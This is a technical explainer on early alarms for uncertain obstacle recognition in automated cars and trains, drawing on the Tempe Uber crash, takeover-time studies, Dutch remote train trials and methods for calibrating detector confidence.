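# Early alarms for uncertain obstacle recognition in automated transport: timing, causes and human takeover

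## What the alarm must do and who receives it

Automated cars, driverless taxis and automated trains look for obstacles with cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. Software trained on labelled examples picks out people, vehicles and debris in the sensor data. The software is sometimes wrong, but there are often signs of doubt before an error causes harm. For example, the label on an object may keep changing, or its confidence score may stay low. An early alarm sends a human a message when these signs appear, while there is still time to brake, steer or send an instruction. A message that asks the human to take control of the vehicle is called a takeover request, or a transition demand in UN vehicle rules. The operator, the person who receives the message, may be behind the wheel or in a control centre many kilometres away.

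### The Tempe collision

A collision in Tempe, Arizona, shows how such a message can come too late. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's own data.

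| Seconds before impact | Label on the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the same two paths |
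| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |

When the alert sounded, the car was doing 40.5 mph (65 km/h) and was less than four metres from the point of impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision.

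The label first changed 5.2 seconds before impact, so signs of uncertainty were present for five seconds before the operator heard anything. An ordinary fault warning would not have alerted the operator sooner, because the system logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB also describes no component that measured uncertainty directly. The evidence was a series of changing labels, which investigators read afterwards.

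According to the NTSB, full braking from 44 mph on that road stops the car in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about two seconds before impact for a complete stop. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and a warning at that moment, without the one-second delay, would still have been too late for a complete stop. To be timely, the alarm would have had to respond to the changing object labels rather than wait for a predicted collision.

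The car had another warning system, but Uber had switched it off. Volvo's factory equipment and Uber's used the same radar frequencies, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with ideal sensors and found that its collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Its automatic brake, acting from 1.4 seconds before impact, would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. An automatic brake can still be useful when a warning is almost useless because a human has to respond to it.

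The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Watching the road was her job, but a supervisor who has looked away is the person who most needs an alarm. In the research the NTSB reviewed, people were very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and even worse when failures were rare. About 19 minutes before the crash, the same system announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That was a routine handover, so it is weak evidence about an emergency, but it shows that she responded to an alert that left her time.

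### From sensor to brake

An automated vehicle turns sensor data into a braking decision in stages. Uber's car collected this data with eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres. A detector finds objects in the data and assigns each one a class, in Uber's case vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". A tracker links each object's detections over time into a track with a speed and a heading. Path prediction combines this track with a goal typical of the class. For example, a vehicle in a lane will probably continue along it. The system then compares the predicted path with the vehicle's own to decide whether to brake.

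At Tempe, the detector's errors also affected path prediction. Whenever an object's class changed, Uber's software discarded its earlier positions when generating a new path. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a succession of new objects, each either stationary or travelling along the adjacent lane. Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions, and in the company's own simulation the new version labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

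The uncertainty about the object was lost before the last stage, which matters for an alarm. The output "Standing still, not in our path" did not show that the label behind it had kept changing. An alarm based only on the last stage would have had nothing to report until 1.5 seconds before impact at the earliest, when the object first lay partly in the car's lane.

The last stage covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator stepped in. Uber included this delay to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger persisted, the system braked at its permitted maximum only if that would prevent the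 collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gently.

Most detectors give each object they report a confidence score between 0 and 1. A person half hidden behind a parked van might be reported as "pedestrian, 0.35". This score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 35 in 100 detections with a score of 0.35 are real pedestrians. Designers usually set a cut-off and discard detections that score below it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector would not report the person behind the van. Failing to report a real obstacle is called a miss, or false negative. Reporting an obstacle where there is none is called a false detection, as when the detector mistakes a life-size figure on an advertising poster for a pedestrian. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false detections.

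Tempe was strictly speaking neither. The detector reported something real from 5.6 seconds onwards, under wrong and changing names.

A false detection also differs from a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when no human action was needed. A correct detection can still cause a false alarm, so Europe's Rail, the EU's research partnership for railways, separates objects from obstacles. Its *D5.2* (2023) gives the example of a car, which is an object while it waits at a secured level crossing but an obstacle if it is standing on the rails. The partners found no generally accepted definition of an obstacle, so they used a working definition of something large enough to present a surface of, for example, 50 by 50 centimetres on the train's own track. They concede that this definition fits a fallen tree badly.

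### Four kinds of operator

The response an alarm can reasonably require depends on who receives it. For road vehicles, the usual scale of automation, set by the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation).

At Level 2 the car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must watch the road constantly. The driver has the best view of any operator, straight through the windscreen, and can brake at once. In principle the alarm only has to direct the driver's attention to the right place. Uber's employee had the same duty, although the company was aiming for Level 4, and its rules required her to hold her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The weakness of this role is that the driver can become complacent. The NTSB had already cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two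 crashes of Level 2 cars, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and at Culver City, California, in 2018.

In Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set limits, and the driver may look away but must be available to take control on request. A driver who has looked away may know nothing about the surrounding traffic when the alarm starts, and so usually needs longer to respond than one who has been watching. An alarm that only prompts the driver to look up is therefore not enough. The alarm must also convey where the danger is and what to do about it, because the driver's only other source is a glance at the road.

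A driverless taxi works at Level 4, which means the system needs no human driver within its area of operation. Its remote operator sees the scene through the car's own cameras, over a mobile network that adds delay, and may be supervising other cars too. Glare that blinds a camera also obscures the operator's view. Once the car has slowed or stopped, the operator can judge whether a shape ahead is a bag or a boulder, or approve a way around it. The operator cannot help with a pedestrian two seconds away, so the car must respond on its own.

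Railways have their own scale, the grades of automation from GoA 0 to GoA 4. *Use cases for obstacle detection and track intrusion detection systems*, by Hyde, Ulianov and colleagues, describes the grades by who does what. At GoA 2 the train starts and stops automatically, while a driver in the cab closes the doors and deals with disruptions. At GoA 3 an attendant on board takes over those duties, and at GoA 4 they too are automatic. The cab is empty at both GoA 3 and GoA 4, and a remote train operator can drive the train, for instance from a control room, when the automation fails. Naumann and Dreßler (2025) of the German Aerospace Center describe this new role.

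This remote driver works with longer distances than any road driver. Trains are heavy and steel wheels grip poorly, so braking takes far longer, and the project for which Hyde and colleagues drew up requirements aims to detect obstacles up to 2,000 metres ahead. A train at 160 km/h covers that distance in 45 seconds. That is much more time than was available in Tempe, but braking uses up a good part of it, and an object that far away occupies very little of the camera image.

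There is still little evidence on how well people do the job. Europe's Rail's *D38.1 Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material* (2026) reports that trainees pick up the basic skills quickly but have trouble with situational awareness, estimating distances and braking to a target. Responding to an obstacle alarm depends on those skills. Hyde and colleagues ask for a live image with the hazard highlighted and its distance shown, which would give remote drivers the distance they find hard to judge by eye.

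The remote driver's role is still being developed. Europe's Rail's *D5.4* (2025) reports no known earlier set of remote-driving use cases like its own. A Dutch field study in Europe's Rail's *D38.3 Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) paired a remote driver with a GoA 2 train, a combination the European programme had never tested before. Europe's Rail's *D38.9 Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) proposes a framework for determining which tasks a remote driver can perform, with separate criteria for normal, low and insufficient performance of the technical link. Brandenburger (2025) presented a plan to run automated and remotely driven freight trains between Rotterdam and Zevenaar for a year, with a safety driver in the cab in every mode.

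### From doubt to action

For any of these operators, an alarm works only if every step succeeds. The system has to detect uncertainty in obstacle recognition, use a rule to determine that it warrants an alarm, and identify the cause, such as glare, distance or an unfamiliar object. The operator then has to understand the message and act on it.

The Tempe system failed early in this chain. It had no measure of uncertainty, so the alarm could sound only after the system predicted a collision. The alarm signalled to the operator that the car was starting a controlled slowdown, but not that a person was ahead or that the software had been unable to classify her.

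The alarm must also leave enough time to act. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the collision if nobody acts, and takeover time is the time from the alarm to the operator's first effective action. Lead time must exceed takeover time plus the time the manoeuvre needs. At Tempe, a full stop needed 2.1 seconds, but the lead time was 0.2 seconds.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links in the chain holds 95 times in 100, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds about 77 times in 100 (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and nearly one dangerous situation in four ends without an effective human response. This is a reason to give the vehicle its own fallback, a minimal risk manoeuvre in which it slows or stops when no human takes over. Uber's fallback was the gentle slowdown, planned so late that the NTSB could not establish whether it had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel.

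How much depends on the fallback is again determined by who operates the train. Europe's Rail describes a use case in which a train can identify its own track only a short way ahead, for example in fog. If there is a driver in the cab (GoA 1 or 2), the system warns the driver; if there is no driver (GoA 3 or 4), the train itself slows to a speed suited to that distance. Both responses require the system to detect that its view is limited. The use case also allows for a worse outcome, in which the software picks the wrong track at a set of points without registering any uncertainty.

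When the software cannot classify an object, the partners suggest a restrictive default, such as braking for anything above a certain size, because a crouching person may look like an animal or a thing. They left the hardest case, where the system can determine neither an obstacle's type nor its distance, to a later safety analysis.

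## How early the alarm must come

An alarm is early enough if the vehicle can still stop before reaching the obstacle after the operator responds. The sensors therefore need to detect the obstacle from at least the total distance the vehicle travels during equipment delays, the operator's response and braking. If their range is shorter than that, the vehicle has to go more slowly or brake without waiting for the operator.

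### Counting back from the obstacle

The distance the vehicle needs, d, is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the time in seconds from detection until braking starts, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared. The first term is the distance covered at full speed before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. A vehicle that slows at a steady rate a takes v/a seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) while braking. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

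The time t is the sum of several delays. The first is the system delay, which is the time the software takes to turn a camera image into an alarm. If the operator is remote, the data link adds a delay in each direction, because the picture and the alarm must travel to the control centre and the command must travel back. The operator also needs time to notice the alarm, understand what is ahead, and move a lever, a pedal or the steering wheel. Finally, the brakes take a moment to build up force. Automatic braking eliminates the human and data-link delays.

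Dividing the formula by v gives the alarm's required lead time, t + v/(2a). The braking term, v/(2a), is half the actual braking time because lead time is calculated as if the vehicle kept its speed all the way to the obstacle.

Trains take much longer to brake than cars. The Volvo at Tempe could have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, whereas a passenger train braking at 1.1 m/s² needs about 18 seconds from the same speed. A car usually travels farther while the human responds than while it brakes, so most of the research on timing concerns drivers.

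### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in Level 3 cars. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually record that input as the moment when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%.

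One of those articles, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), analysed 520 takeovers from earlier studies. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Favarò and colleagues (2019) looked at 1,143 takeovers in road tests by four manufacturers, where the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues infer from the gap that simulators and real cars give different results. The drivers' role may also explain part of the gap, since people who test automated cars on public roads are normally there to watch the road, while the Level 3 driver for whom the alarm is meant may be reading or watching a film.

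Drivers take over more slowly in heavy traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation made little difference. Körber and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but Li and colleagues (2018) measured 4.33 seconds for older drivers who had been reading and 3.61 seconds for younger ones.

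None of these averages is a safe design value. Takeover times are skewed to the right: most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer. The dense-traffic result had a mean of 3.52 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.17. If those times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about 44 drivers in 100 would be slower than the mean, and an alarm timed to the mean would come too late for them. One in 20 would need more than 5.7 seconds, and one in 100 more than 7.1. On the same assumption, the one-in-20 value for the older readers, whose times varied more, is 7.8 seconds. To give 95 drivers in 100 enough time to take over, the designer would have to allow between 1.6 and 1.8 times the mean in these two cases, plus any time needed for the manoeuvre.

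A car that could predict how long its driver will need to take over could keep less time in reserve. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested how well this can be predicted. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself along a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Seven seconds before the car would have reached two crashed vehicles in its lane, it beeped three times and displayed a written takeover request. Each driver went through nine combinations of traffic and memory load, and 479 takeovers were complete enough to analyse.

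After every takeover the drivers rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. Liang calls the difference between the two ratings spare capacity. Grouped by spare capacity, the average takeover times lay close to a straight line:

takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

A driver who felt three points short of what the situation demanded would take about 4 seconds, and one who felt they had three points to spare would take about 2. Spare capacity was lower in denser traffic and with a harder memory task.

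Spare capacity explained 96% of the variation between the group averages but only 13% of the variation between individual takeovers, where the prediction was off by 0.94 seconds on average. Thirteen driver characteristics, including age, trust in automation and annual mileage, explained about 1% of the variation on their own and did not significantly improve the prediction from spare capacity. Liang considers predictions from spare capacity reliable. That holds for groups, but an alarm has to work for the individual driver. The spare capacity ratings also came from a questionnaire after the event, so designers have to plan for slow drivers until a car can estimate spare capacity while it is driving.

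### From first movement to understanding

A driver can move the controls before understanding the situation. ISO, the international standards body, defines takeover time as ending when manual driving starts, which researchers interpret in two ways. Some stop the clock when the driver's hands return to the wheel, but this time varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer to stop it at the driver's first conscious input. However, they usually measure that input by a threshold on a control, so a 2-degree turn of the wheel counts whether the driver jerked it in surprise or had checked the mirror and chosen a gap.

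The review gives no figure for how long drivers need to regain their understanding of the scene. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that varied the time budget, which is the lead time a driver receives. Seven seconds is a common choice, but Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers still understood the situation poorly with that budget, and Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported that it may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Recommended budgets in the reviewed experiments ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

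Liang and colleagues subtracted the measured takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from these recommendations. This left an average of 6.00 seconds, which they call the takeover buffer. The buffer has to cover looking around, deciding and completing the manoeuvre after the first input, so it is an upper limit on the time the recommended budgets leave for understanding rather than a measurement of it. A designer who allowed only for takeover time would leave out more than two thirds of the recommended budget.

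Takeover time also depends on the time budget. Drivers in the experiment by Gold and colleagues took over in 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and in 2.89 when they had seven. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 with an eleven-second one. Drivers under time pressure take over sooner, but they also tend to overreact and to drive worse afterwards, so a fast takeover in a test with a short budget is not evidence that the budget was long enough.

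A takeover request can also come too early. If it comes long before the driver can see a reason for it, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve as the time budget grows, level off, and then decline gently, but they have not measured this curve. Drivers' preferences also differ, and older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds, as does UN Regulation 157.

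At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in ten seconds and 194 metres in seven. The lidar on Uber's car had a range of just over 100 metres, which a car at that speed covers in 3.6 seconds. An obstacle first detected at that distance leaves less time than any of the recommended time budgets. Liang therefore excludes sudden obstacles and leaves them to automatic fallbacks. The budgets suit predictable events, such as roadworks, severe weather or the end of the stretch where the car may drive itself. To give a Level 3 driver ten seconds' warning of uncertain obstacle recognition, the alarm usually has to respond to conditions that impair recognition, such as fog, before any particular obstacle is in view.

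### Fifty metres of sight

Trains have the same problem, but their brakes are much weaker. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch field trial that provides nearly every number needed for the formula. Between June and September 2025, a converted regional passenger train completed 49 driverless runs between Hengelo and Enschede without passengers. The runs covered about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes, all in daylight and mostly in dry weather. A safety driver rode along, and for some tests a remote driver in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away, stood ready to take over.

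The engineers measured how far away the train's two sets of sensors could detect obstacles while it stood still in a shunting yard at Amersfoort. One set was a stereo camera, which estimates distance from the slight difference between two images. The other was a box containing a lidar, a long-range camera and other cameras. The stereo camera consistently detected a person up to 50 metres away, and the lidar box up to 70. For another train or a buffer stop, the range was 70 metres for the stereo camera and 90 for the lidar box.

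The test conditions were favourable. Visibility was good, and the "person" was a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest, dressed like a railway worker rather than a trespasser. Only the stereo camera was active on the moving train, because the team doubted the lidar box's reliability and wanted a simple system. The shorter range therefore applies to the actual runs.

The lidar box's recognition software could pick out obstacles in the camera images beyond 90 metres, but at that distance too few laser points came back to locate them. The system could detect that something was there without being able to determine how far away it was or whether it stood on the track. Such a detection can't be used to calculate a braking curve, though it might be enough for an early warning to a human.

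Braakman and colleagues estimated the system delay by adding up the longest cycles of four computer stages, which came to a little over 0.4 seconds. They did not know how long it took to capture the image, pass it through the network and build up brake force, so they rounded the total up to one second based on field experience. They assumed full braking at 1.1 m/s². The last column below is calculated with an extra five seconds for a human.

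| Speed | Distance in the 1 s delay | Braking distance | Total, automatic braking | Total with 5 s for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.6 m | 14.0 m | 20 m | 48 m |
| 34 km/h | 9.4 m | 40.4 m | 50 m | 98 m |
| 40 km/h | 11.1 m | 56.1 m | 68 m | 123 m |
| 80 km/h | 22.2 m | 224.5 m | 247 m | 358 m |

With 50 metres of sight, 34 km/h is the highest speed from which the train can stop on its own, and Braakman and colleagues draw the same conclusion. That speed leaves no safety margin. The system was meant to stop the train at least 15 metres short of an obstacle, which by calculation would lower the limit to about 28 km/h. The stereo camera's distance estimates could be off by up to 10%. On slippery rails the train might not brake at 1.1 m/s², and at half that rate the limit would be about 25 km/h, even without the 15-metre gap. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle is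 stationary.

The line itself is much faster, with a limit of 125 km/h. The trial report gives the train's top speed as 80 km/h in one passage and 125 km/h in others. By calculation, a train travelling at 80 km/h that detects a person 50 metres away still hits them at about 75 km/h. Even the 40 km/h limit in stations is too high for the stereo camera, although a train due to stop there will already be slowing down. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a 30 km/h limit for the rest of the route, which would reduce efficiency somewhat, and adding detectors beside the track at curves and level crossings.

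All of this concerns a train that brakes by itself. Putting a human between detection and brake, with five seconds to notice, understand and act, raises t from one second to six:

50 = 6v + v²/2.2

The solution is 5.8 metres per second, or about 21 km/h. The lidar box's 70 metres would allow 27 km/h instead of 41. If the human needs ten seconds to take over, the permissible speed with 50 metres of sight drops to 14 km/h. The five-second takeover time is an assumption, because the takeover times above come from car drivers, and a remote train driver also has to wait for the data link.

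The trial's obstacle tests with a moving train took place at 20 km/h, the speed limit in the shunting yard. This is close to the highest speed at which a remote driver could have taken part in the response. Allowing five seconds for the driver, the train needs 48 of its 50 metres to stop. Above that highest speed, the train must start braking before the driver can respond, so the alarm can only inform the driver of a stop already under way.

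Longer-range sensors would allow an earlier alarm. At the 2,000-metre target that Hyde and colleagues describe, a train travelling at 160 km/h would have about 25 seconds before it had to start braking at the same 1.1 m/s² (own calculation), which is enough time for a human to do a good deal. The Dutch trial's range was only 50 metres, so the timing of the alarm depends heavily on the sensors.

### One second to correct a signal

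A companion trial on the same line did involve a human, but for signals rather than obstacles. In this trial, mentioned earlier, a remote driver supervised a GoA 2 train. The train read trackside signals and referred doubtful ones to the driver (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026, *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station*). This is one of the closest tests to an alarm for uncertain recognition.

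The train's software looked for signals in images from a stereo camera and worked out their aspect, meaning the colour, any number shown with it, and whether either was flashing. It then compared each signal's position with a digital map to check that the signal applied to the train's own track. The recognition model also had to reach a minimum confidence, often 70%, or the system sent nothing to the remote driver.

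A reading that passed these checks appeared as a proposal on a display on the remote driver's desk. If the system rated the reading highly reliable, the display accepted it automatically, though the driver could still change it. If the rating was low, the driver had to confirm or correct the reading on a keypad before the train passed the signal.

The system read most signals correctly but misread some, especially in difficult light, and the remote driver then had to correct it quickly. On average it could interpret a signal reliably only 30 to 40 metres before the train reached it, a distance a train covers in about one second at 125 km/h. In that second, its proposed reading had to reach Utrecht and the driver had to compare it with the video. If the reading was wrong, the driver also had to key in the colour, the number and whether each was flashing, press Enter, and wait for the correction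 to travel back. Drivers generally could not finish in time, and succeeded only when the train was slower or the system read the signal earlier.

Braakman and colleagues propose cameras with more zoom or, with the present equipment, a speed of 80 to 100 km/h. The arithmetic does not support the lower speed as a solution:

| Speed | Time over 30 to 40 m | Reading distance needed for 5 s |
|---|---|---|
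| 125 km/h | 0.9 to 1.2 s | 174 m |
| 100 km/h | 1.1 to 1.4 s | 139 m |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 to 1.8 s | 111 m |

Slowing from 125 to 80 km/h gains little more than half a second. The average driver in the car studies needed more than 1.8 seconds to make a first input, and these remote drivers had to make up to five entries. The train would have to run at 22 to 29 km/h to give them five seconds with the present reading distance.

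A correction that meets the deadline may still come too late to stop the train at a red signal. The deadline was the moment the train passed the signal, which is early enough to change the speed limit beyond it. But braking from 80 km/h takes about 225 metres, so if the system has read a red signal as green, a correction at that point cannot stop the train before the signal. One of the two remote drivers, who was watching the video, once braked for a red signal when the automatic system had not begun to, without waiting for a question on the display. Both drivers were confident when margins were ample but hesitated to supervise the train close to its limits, because the remote connection left them less time to intervene.

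The late proposals were partly a problem of matching signals to tracks. According to Braakman and colleagues, the system detected the signals in good time but could not determine which of them applied to its own track until it was close. It therefore had evidence of uncertainty well before it had a reliable reading, but it waited for that reading before asking the operator. An alarm triggered by the first unresolved detection would give the operator more time, but it would also raise more questions that the system would have resolved by itself a moment later.

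## Measuring doubt about an obstacle the system has seen

An alarm that sounds at the first unresolved detection needs a measure of how unresolved that detection is. The detector already provides a confidence score, which the Dutch signal trial used to decide which readings to send to the remote driver. But a score of 0.7 does not usually mean that 70% of readings with that score are right.

### Why a score is not a probability

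A detector's final layer produces a number for each class, which a fixed formula converts to a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes this score towards 1 for real objects and towards 0 for everything else. A network that has fitted its training images very closely also gives extreme scores to new images, including the ones it gets wrong. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes this overconfidence as a known fault of detectors built on deep neural networks. The score also covers only the class. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector can be confident about what an object is but less certain where it is.

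To check whether a detector is calibrated, engineers run it on labelled images, sort its detections into bins by score, and compare each bin's mean score with the share of its detections that are real. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |s_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, n is the total number of detections, s_b is the mean score in bin b, and p_b is the share of detections in bin b that are real. A value of zero is perfect.

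In an invented example, one bin holds 1,000 detections with a mean score of 0.65, and 480 of them correspond to real objects, so the gap is |0.65 − 0.48| = 0.17. If the detector made 5,000 detections in total, this bin has a weight of 0.2 and adds 0.034 to the ECE. An alarm that displayed the score to the operator as "65% certain" would mislead, because fewer than half of these objects exist.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not by itself make a score useful for an alarm. Suppose 48% of detections are real and the detector gives every detection a score of 0.48. Its ECE is zero, yet the score can't separate a pedestrian from a shadow. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) therefore also test how well the score ranks detections, by discarding the most doubtful ones first and measuring the accuracy of the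 rest. The ECE also leaves out every object the detector missed, and catching those objects requires a different kind of monitor.

### Poor data and missing experience

A detection can be doubtful because the image holds too little information, for example when rain covers the lens or a distant pedestrian is only a few pixels high. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data contained nothing like the object, such as a horse-drawn carriage, even if the image is clear. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can't add detail to the image of the distant pedestrian. The vehicle needs a better sensor or a closer view for that, and moving closer reduces the lead time.

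Bad weather can cause doubt both because the system wasn't trained on it and because it obscures the camera's view. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, classify the first cause as missing experience. Training on rainy images removes the doubt due to missing experience, but drops on the lens still hide whatever is behind them.

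A detector can estimate the first kind in a single pass. Alongside each edge of a box, the network outputs σ, the size of the error it expects there, and training minimises the penalty

(error)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term is large when σ is small and the edge turns out to be far off. The second grows with σ, so the network can't keep the penalty low by always predicting a big error. For an edge that is 10 pixels off, the penalty is 13.2 with σ = 2, 2.8 with σ = 10 and 3.9 with σ = 50. It is lowest when σ equals the actual error. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this estimate varied with occlusion, distance and image quality. Estimating σ adds almost no computing time. However, the network learns σ from familiar objects, so there is no particular reason for σ to be large when the object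 is new.

### Running several versions of the detector

To find gaps in a detector's training, engineers run several versions of it on the same image and compare their answers. If the versions were trained on many cyclists but no carriages, they will give similar answers for a cyclist but tend to disagree about a carriage, because nothing in training made them agree on it.

If four versions all give a shape a score of 0.5 for "pedestrian", the matching scores suggest that the picture is ambiguous because the data is poor. If two give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the disagreement suggests gaps in training. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the individual scores are needed to tell them apart.

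There are two common ways to get the versions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) proposed deep ensembles, which train the same network several times from different random starting values. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed a substitute that needs less computation, based on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. They left dropout on after training, so each pass over the same image uses a slightly different network. Müller and colleagues tried 5 to 20 passes per image.

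A program then groups overlapping boxes that have the same class label, and each group becomes one detection. The spread of the box edges within a group measures doubt about the object's position, and the combined scores measure doubt about whether the object is there and what it is.

Both methods take extra time. If one pass takes 50 milliseconds, twenty passes in a row take a second, as long as the entire system delay that the Dutch engineers assumed for their train. An ensemble also has to keep all its networks in memory. Neither method offers a guarantee, because the spread is an estimate and can be too small.

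Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on Cityscapes, a set of urban street images, and on the same images with artificial fog limiting visibility to 150 metres.

| Method | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | Time | Model size (million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | 11.8% | 17.1% | 10.7 ms | 43 |
| Dropout, five passes in parallel | 10.9% | 14.6% | 18.4 ms | 43 |
| Ensemble of five | 9.8% | 12.1% | 53.4 ms | 89 |

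In fog, the ensemble's scores were almost as well calibrated as the single model's were in clear conditions, but its detection accuracy was hardly better than the single model's in fog. The ensemble's mean average precision, the usual benchmark measure, was 26.4 in fog and 38.8 without fog, compared with 26.1 and 37.8 for the single model. The running times cover only the last part of the network, because all versions shared the part that first processes the image. Five complete detectors would take considerably longer to run.

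Beemelmanns and colleagues got the opposite result on nuScenes, a driving data set with camera, lidar and radar recordings. With six dropout passes or an ensemble of six models, both methods calibrated slightly worse than the raw scores. The camera detector's ECE was 8.6% with raw scores, 9.5% with dropout and 9.1% with an ensemble, and its accuracy fell as well. They blame the grouping step, which merged boxes from neighbouring objects because nuScenes street scenes are crowded with small objects such as traffic cones.

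Yang and colleagues' tests confirm that this step matters. Their method, which runs five sets of detection queries through one model, had an ECE of 14.1% when they averaged the scores within each group, worse than the single model's 11.8%. The ECE fell to 10.4% when they instead multiplied the highest score in the group by the share of the five sets that had found the object. For example, an object found by three of the five sets, with a top score of 0.9, gets 0.54. A designer considering an ensemble should therefore test the grouping on crowded scenes before adding the extra models.

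A more serious problem for an alarm is that the measured doubt may rise too little when conditions change. Müller and colleagues tested dropout and a related method that skips whole blocks of the network on everyday photographs and on images that differed increasingly from them, ranging from bad weather to cartoons and tattoos. Accuracy fell sharply, while the measured uncertainty rose only slightly. The weather images, which are more relevant to driving than the tattoos, were part of this trend.

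Grewal and colleagues report better results from a driving simulator. Both methods flagged most failures several seconds in advance, which is the lead time an operator needs, and the ensemble did so without false alarms. But the network in that experiment only steered the car along its lane, and a failure meant leaving the road, so the result may not apply to obstacle recognition.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

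Engineers can also correct the detector's scores without changing the detector. They run it on labelled images that it has not trained on, compare its scores with the outcomes, and fit a curve that converts each raw score into one that better matches how often the detector is right. In operation, the correction is a short calculation or a table look-up, so it adds almost no delay.

The simplest curve, temperature scaling, divides the number behind the score by a constant before converting it to the range from 0 to 1. This pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5 but never past it, so it could not turn 0.65 into 0.48 in the invented bin above. Platt scaling also adds a shift, so it can move a score across 0.5. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases.

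Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted these curves on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest. They then repeated the test with ten artificial disturbances of the camera and lidar data, each at three strengths.

| ECE with isotonic regression | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Lidar, normal | Lidar, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
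| One curve for all classes | 7.5% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| One curve per class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| One curve per class, with familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The separate curves matter because a detector may be overconfident about barriers and underconfident about cars, and one curve can't correct both.

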